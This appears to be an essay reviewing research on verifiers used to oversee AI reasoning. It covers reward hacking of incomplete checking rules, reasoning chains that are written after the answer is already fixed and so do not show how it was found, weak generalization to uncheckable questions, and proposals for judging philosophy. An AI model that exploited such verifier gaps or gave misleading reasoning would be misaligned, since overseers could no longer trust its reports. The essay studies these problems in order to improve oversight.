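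A model can exploit even an explicit rule if the rule doesn't cover everything that matters. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) illustrates this with a toy task in which a model must output 12 digits but the rule checks only the last two. A response with only those two right earns the same reward as a correct one, and only occasional audits of the whole response can distinguish them.

The advantage of rules is that they are easier to repair. The LongCat developers could trace the failure to their code and fix it there, while Huang and colleagues had no line of code to correct.

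Verifiers that check only the final answer have a larger gap that such repairs can't close. They judge the answer almost perfectly but don't evaluate the reasoning behind it. Oversight requires sound reasoning too, so every right answer with flawed reasoning is a false acceptance, and training rewards it in full.

### Whether a valid chain shows how the model found its answer

Suppose a model recalls from its training data that the numbers from 1 to 20 add up to 210, and then writes out the argument that ten pairs each add up to 21. The argument is valid, but the model did not use it to find the answer.

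Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested how often something like this happens. To measure a chain's *causal importance*, they cut it off after each of its T tokens (words or parts of words) and make the model answer at once. If pₖ is the probability that the model gives its eventual answer after k tokens, then

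causal importance = average over k of JS(pₖ, p_T).

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If the model gives 210 a probability of 0.9 before it writes anything, and that probability never changes, the result is 0. If the probability is 0.1 for the first half of the chain and 0.9 for the second half, the result is about 0.18, using natural logarithms.

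Their other measure, *sufficiency*, tests what a reader can learn from the chain. They delete the answer from the chain and ask another language model for the answer twice, once with the original question and once without it. The chain scores 1 if the two replies agree and 0 otherwise. The test is lenient because a chain can point to an answer and still skip important steps.

Yu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 40 kinds of puzzle, using a program that checked only its answers. Accuracy improved, but causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1, which suggests that the model's answer was largely fixed before it wrote the chain. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

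As a check, they trained the same model to answer without writing a chain. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, this worked about as well as training with chains, and slightly better on average. On the other tasks, accuracy was 18 points higher with chains. The models were small and many of the puzzles simple, so larger models may depend more on their chains when a problem is too hard to solve without one.

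The problem was also fairly easy to reduce. On eight of the worst tasks, Yu and colleagues trained the model on a few chains written by a stronger model before starting reinforcement learning. With 64 of these examples, causal importance after reinforcement learning was about 0.4, compared with 0.05 without them, and sufficiency was about 0.65, compared with less than 0.1. Adding either measure to the reward also raised both without reducing accuracy. But a measure used as a reward can be hacked like any other reward. Yu and colleagues anticipated that a chain might merely repeat the question, and found that sufficiency still improved under a stricter version of the measure that removes such repetition.

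Even if a chain had high causal importance, that would not prove that the model reasoned as the chain describes. Cutting the chain short shows that the answer depends on the text, but the text could affect the model in ways that have little to do with the text's meaning to a reader.

Even a perfect verifier can't show whether a model used the reasoning it wrote, because by definition the verdict depends only on the problem and the written steps. If one model derives 210 from the pairing argument and another recalls 210 and then writes the same argument, the verifier must give both chains the same verdict, and accepting both is correct. Better training data, a lower error rate, or replacing the learned verifier with Lean wouldn't change this.

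This does not matter to someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true, but it matters more when an AI system makes decisions. Suppose a system books a flight and gives a valid argument that the flight is the cheapest that meets the traveler's requirements. A verifier can check that the argument is sound, but not whether the system would have booked the same flight if a cheaper suitable one had been available.

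## Whether reliability carries over to questions nobody can check

Overseers need a verifier most when they have no correct verdicts to test it against, such as when an AI system defends a legal argument that no court has heard or a claim about what people owe to future generations. Yang and colleagues point out that on expert-level tasks, human evaluators may need a model's help even to find the errors. So people have to rely on a verifier for questions other than the ones they tested it on.

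The verifier may have learned something that matches validity only on questions people can check. Suppose one verifier has learned to recognize valid reasoning, and another has learned to predict what experts would accept. The two give identical verdicts on reasoning that experts judge correctly, so expert labels on such reasoning can't distinguish them. They differ only on reasoning that would fool the experts, which the second verifier accepts.

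### From easy problems to hard ones

Researchers can imitate questions nobody can check by withholding the answers to hard problems during training. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, used the MATH competition problems, which come in five levels of difficulty. They trained generators and verifiers only on levels 1 to 3, then had the verifiers help choose answers at all five levels. Each of a generator's solutions counted as a vote for its answer, weighted by the verifier's score. If three solutions with scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2 give the answer 12, and two with scores of 0.9 and 0.8 give 15, 15 wins by 1.7 to 0.7.

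This weighted vote beat a simple majority vote, by a wider margin on hard problems than on easy ones. The method also helped with programming. When a verifier trained only on introductory problems picked the best of 16 programs, the larger generator solved 10.7% of interview-level problems, compared with 3.3% when it wrote a single program.

The verifiers were much less useful as a source of reward. A small generator trained on the easy problems, with a program checking its answers, solved 14.1% of the hard ones. When training also used the verifier's scores and included hard problems for which those scores were the only reward, the generator solved 14.9%, or about two more problems out of roughly 260.

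Sun and colleagues judged their verifiers mainly by the answers the verifiers helped select, not by their verdicts on steps. Results on steps are less encouraging. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) compares several small verifiers on ProcessBench, which tests whether a verifier can find the first wrong step in a solution. Skywork-PRM-1.5B scored 59.0 on grade-school problems but only about 19 on each of the two olympiad-level sets. A new verifier trained only on MATH problems scored higher on both olympiad-level sets, but Skywork's scores there were easy to beat. Harder problems also tend to have longer solutions, which may explain part of the drop.

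Verifiers that write out their reasoning seem to carry over better than those that only output a score. *Generative Verifiers* (2024) reports that one trained only on grade-school problems was 6.4 times as sample-efficient on competition problems as score-only verifiers. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), a generator trained on problems with hard-to-check answers, with a language model as judge and no answer key, scored 43.4, compared with 39.6 for one trained the usual way, on easy-to-check problems with known answers.

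The researchers in all these studies could run their tests only because they knew the answers to the hard problems. This also made the problems more familiar to the models than a truly new question would be, because people had already solved similar problems and written about the solutions. Sun and colleagues' base model had trained on mathematical text before it saw any labels.

### Questions without an answer key

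Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UQ*, tried verifiers on 500 unsolved questions, on subjects from mathematics to history, that they collected from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Their verifiers were pipelines that repeatedly asked language models whether an answer fitted the question, whether it contained errors and whether it was correct. To compare the pipelines, they first ran them on 500 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions with known answers.

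Only about 13% of those exam answers were right, so a verifier that rejected everything would have been correct 87% of the time. No pipeline in the main comparison did that well, and the best was correct 85.4% of the time. Its acceptance was still informative, since about 40% of the answers it accepted (16 of about 40) were right, compared with 13% of all the answers.

The default pipeline then accepted 144 answers to the unsolved questions. People were able to check 91 of these and found 10 (11%) to be right. Many of the wrong ones cited references that don't exist.

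Despite this low figure, the pipeline may have been no worse at judging answers to unsolved questions than answers to exam questions. If just under 3% of the answers it received were right, a verifier with the same error rates as the best one on the exam would also be right about only 11% of the answers it accepted. Nobody knows what share was right, because finding out would require checking the rejected answers too. The models in this study date from 2025, and current ones would probably do better, but a stronger verifier doesn't remove this difficulty.

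### From mathematics to medicine and law

People can also use a verifier in a new field where experts could check its judgments but rarely have time. *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a test built from 6,500 medical questions, each with a correct reasoning chain and a copy containing planted errors. 86 physicians helped to review the test. One flawed chain includes an invented lab result but still reaches the correct diagnosis.

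The best verifier trained on mathematics caught 31.7% of the faulty steps, compared with 75.7% for one trained on medical chains. The medical verifier had an advantage because its training errors were made the same way as the test errors. Even so, it caught 97.5% of altered numbers but only 69% of the errors where the chain left out a safety check and 53% of those where it skipped a prerequisite. Omissions are presumably harder to catch because the chain contains no false statement to notice.

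Transfer from medicine to mathematics worked better. The medical verifier was trained without step labels for mathematics but scored 55.3 on ProcessBench, about the same as a verifier trained on the human labels in PRM800K. When Zheng and colleagues gave a different base model the same medical training, it did slightly better on medicine but scored only 25.2 on ProcessBench. Developers could not have predicted this difference without testing both models on mathematics, and no equivalent test exists for questions nobody can check.

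Other studies report mixed results on how well mathematical verifiers work in other fields. *RL of Thoughts* (2025) found that a mathematical verifier's scores correlated with right answers on science and common-sense questions, while *ContextPRM* (2025) reports that such verifiers generalize poorly outside mathematics. These findings can be compatible, since a verifier's scores can correlate with right answers even if it misses most faulty steps. *ContextPRM* improves transfer by training on whether each step is coherent with its context, instead of whether it is correct. This creates a risk for oversight, because a coherent chain can start from a false premise.

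Some skill transfers between subjects. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a simple classifier to judge whether answers to science questions met stated criteria. It scored 0.718 out of 1 on medical questions without any medical labels, though a classifier trained on medicine did better.

The evidence on law is thin. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) describes a reward developed for medical tasks. The generator trained with it also improved by 5.6 points on legal tasks and 7.4 on financial ones. This shows that the generator learned something useful outside medicine, but it doesn't show that the reward could have judged a legal argument. None of these studies tested whether a verifier trained on mathematics can judge a step like the one about the tenant's penalty clause.

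### Philosophical judgment as a black box

Philosophy is the extreme case, because philosophers have no answer key and often disagree about methods as well as conclusions. The computer engineer Wei Dai described two ways of getting an AI to do philosophy in *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”* (2013). In the *black-box* approach, the AI uses the minds of human philosophers to help it solve problems, although its builders don't understand how philosophers do philosophy. In the *white-box* approach, the builders first understand philosophy well enough to write it down as an algorithm. (The third approach is to solve all the philosophical problems beforehand.) A verifier trained on philosophers' verdicts would be a black box in two ways, since nobody could state the criterion the philosophers used or the one the network learned.

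In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Dai compares philosophy to a machine that can revise its answer any number of times. If the machine solves a problem, it eventually stops revising and its last answer is correct, but an observer can never tell whether the current answer is the last. Philosophers also keep changing their minds as new arguments appear. Dai worries that a network could imitate everything they have written so far and still settle on different final answers from theirs. Comparing its output with their past writing would not reveal the difference.

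Dai divides philosophical reasoning into three parts: proposing arguments, evaluating them, and updating a hidden state of mind that affects how one proposes and evaluates them. He grants that it might work to train a network only to evaluate arguments and then search for the ones it rates highest, but he sees no basis for confidence that the other two parts can safely be left out. Those parts are also very hard to learn, because there is little data on how people come up with new ideas and nobody can observe the hidden state.

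The history of philosophy gives some support to this worry. In the 1930s the logical positivists held that a statement about the world is meaningless unless experience could verify it, a view few philosophers accept today. A verifier trained on the positivists' verdicts might have learned their standard accurately and kept applying it, because its training data would not have included philosophers' later rejection of that standard.

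The white-box approach would avoid this problem, but it is at an early stage. AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* offers candidate definitions and a tentative formalization, which are far from rules that two philosophers could apply and get the same result. Joe Carlsmith raises a further doubt in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026). He thinks the right way to extend human concepts, especially in ethics, may be partly peculiar to humans. If so, an AI could be excellent at mathematics and science without having learned it.

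### The Carl plan

In 2026 the research organization Forethought published a proposal for using checkable questions to choose an AI's methods for uncheckable ones. Bentham’s Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, credits the idea to the researcher Carl Shulman and calls it the "Carl plan". (Bentham's Bulldog is the pen name of Matthew Adelstein.) It has three steps:

1. Train several superintelligent AIs to follow different "epistemic constitutions", meaning broad approaches to reasoning. They might differ in how much weight they give to intuitions, or in how they trade off simplicity against fit with the data.
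2. Find out which constitutions do best on questions with checkable answers, in fields such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting.
3. Put philosophical questions to the AIs with the best constitutions, and trust their answers.

The plan combines a track record with norms that people could write down. But like DeepSeek's grading rubric, a norm such as "prefer simpler theories" is not an explicit rule, because two careful reasoners can apply it differently.

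Bentham's Bulldog raises the main objection, which is that the right way of reasoning may differ between questions people can check and questions they can't. Success in science may mostly come from finding simple theories that fit the data, while success in ethics may depend on starting with the right intuitions. The article replies that the plan gets about as close to the right answers as people can, and that if it fails, it is hard to see what else could give them assurance. It adds that a superintelligent AI might have better intuitions than people, since it would probably lack common biases such as neglecting the scale of a problem.

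This reply shows at most that the plan is the best one available. People could have good reason to follow it without any reason to believe it leads to the right place, like Reichenbach's blind man on the mountain path. The plan also helps people choose only between norms that affect checkable answers. Suppose two constitutions are identical except that, in ethics, one gives priority to intuitions about particular cases and the other to general principles. They will get the same score on every question in mathematics and forecasting, so the test can't distinguish them, but they may lead to opposite answers about ethics.

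In the comments on Forethought's newsletter, a reader argued that people can adjust for such differences instead of simply extrapolating from test results. Bentham's Bulldog suggested also testing the AIs on philosophical questions where people are confident of the answer. The reader thought this was an improvement but incomplete, because someone has to decide which answers to label as right, and proposed also asking whether the AIs' basic norms are plausible in themselves.

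That seems right, and it favors stated norms over learned ones. People can debate whether intuitions about particular cases deserve priority, even if no test could settle it, but they can't debate a learned verifier's criterion because nobody knows what it is.

Another exchange in the comments suggests when it is reasonable to extend a track record to cases people cannot check. Bentham's Bulldog gave the example that stars continue to exist after they pass beyond the edge of the visible universe. A reader replied that people know this from physics, which they have tested extensively and which implies that nothing special happens at that edge. Lean's users have a similar reason to trust it on a theorem nobody has proved before, since the kernel applies the same rules to every proof. Nobody has a comparable theory implying that a learned verifier will judge uncheckable questions the way it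 judges checkable ones.

### Is recognizing good reasoning easier than producing it?

Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, also describes an "escalating ladder", in which philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, the best of those AIs grade the next generation, and so on. This works only if each generation can recognize philosophy that is better than what it can produce. Small risks of bad grading would also add up over the generations, as small risks of error do over the steps of a long reasoning chain. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed Adelstein for Forethought's podcast, doubted that this kind of repeated self-evaluation would work well enough.

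For some mathematical problems, recognizing a solution is easier than finding one. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Anyone can check a proposed route by following it, but finding one can take an enormous search. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) uses this problem as a test case and proves that a model can learn to score correct answers above incorrect ones without becoming much more likely to write a correct one. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) extends the idea to reasoning chains by treating a chain as a path from premises to a conclusion, so that a verifier only has to check the given path, while a generator has to find one. This assumes that the verifier can judge each step, which is in doubt when no one has a rule for the step.

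In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) tested the claim for simple facts. They invented facts, such as a cure for a made-up disease, and trained eight open models on sentences stating them. All the models learned to recognize a correct statement before they could reliably produce the answer. When the researchers changed a fact and continued training, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one as well. A model can therefore be better at recognizing correct answers than at producing them and still accept false ones.

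The advantage also disappeared when the models had too little to learn from. Davidson and colleagues asked leading models about share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For the least documented facts, the models could neither produce nor recognize the answer. Questions that nobody has answered are an extreme case of this, though a model may be able to reason out an answer instead of recalling one.

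Nie and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 answered about 20% of the hard exam questions correctly but correctly judged 65% of other models' answers. These figures aren't comparable, because random guessing would judge about half the answers correctly. Rejecting every answer would probably have scored higher still, since most of them were wrong.

For philosophy, the claim is mostly an assumption. Bentham's Bulldog argues that it is easier to see that Derek Parfit, a leading moral philosopher, is doing very good philosophy than to do it at that level. But recognizing a philosopher's skill doesn't show whether their conclusions are right, since equally skilled philosophers reach opposite ones. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that the ideal Kantian may be no better or worse a philosopher than the ideal utilitarian. One commenter found it "not at all obvious" that recognizing good philosophy is easier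 than doing it.

Recognizing a sound philosophical argument may even be harder than writing one. A Hamiltonian cycle contains everything needed to check it, while a philosophical argument is sound only if every possible objection fails, including those nobody has thought of yet. Similarly, according to Dai, a proof can settle a mathematical debate, but there may be no fixed number of rounds that would settle a philosophical one.

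### Evidence that could still bear on such verdicts

Some questions that nobody can check today will have answers later. Overseers can record a verifier's verdicts on open conjectures, forecasts and untested legal arguments, and score them as the answers arrive. But the questions that people settle first are probably the easier ones. Suppose a verifier accepts 100 claims, and ten years later people have settled 30 of them and found 27 true. The verifier was right about 90% of the settled claims, but its accuracy on all 100 could be anywhere from 27% to 97%. Many philosophical questions may never be settled.

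Researchers can see immediately whether verifiers agree, but verifiers trained on the same human writing are likely to share mistakes. On uncheckable questions, nobody can measure how many they share. Bentham's Bulldog suggests looking for agreement between AIs produced by very different methods, which should help. When a commenter on Dai's article proposed comparing many models of philosophical reasoning with one another and with human reasoning, Dai replied that they might all fail on whole classes of problems that nobody yet knows to test. Disagreement is easier to interpret, because at least one verifier must be wrong.

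Testers can know the correct verdict on an argument by planting an error in it, even when nobody knows whether its conclusion is true. A philosopher could take an essay on personal identity and change the meaning of a key term halfway through, or remove a premise that the conclusion needs. A verifier that accepts the altered essay is wrong, whatever the truth about personal identity is. Testers could also write two arguments with the same flaw but opposite conclusions. If the verifier rejects only one of them, its verdict probably depends on the conclusion instead of the reasoning.

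Tests that plant errors in essays measure false acceptances better than false rejections, since nobody can be sure that the original essay was sound. They also cover only the errors that testers know how to plant. For example, the logical positivists probably couldn't have planted the error in their own standard of meaning, though they could have planted many others.
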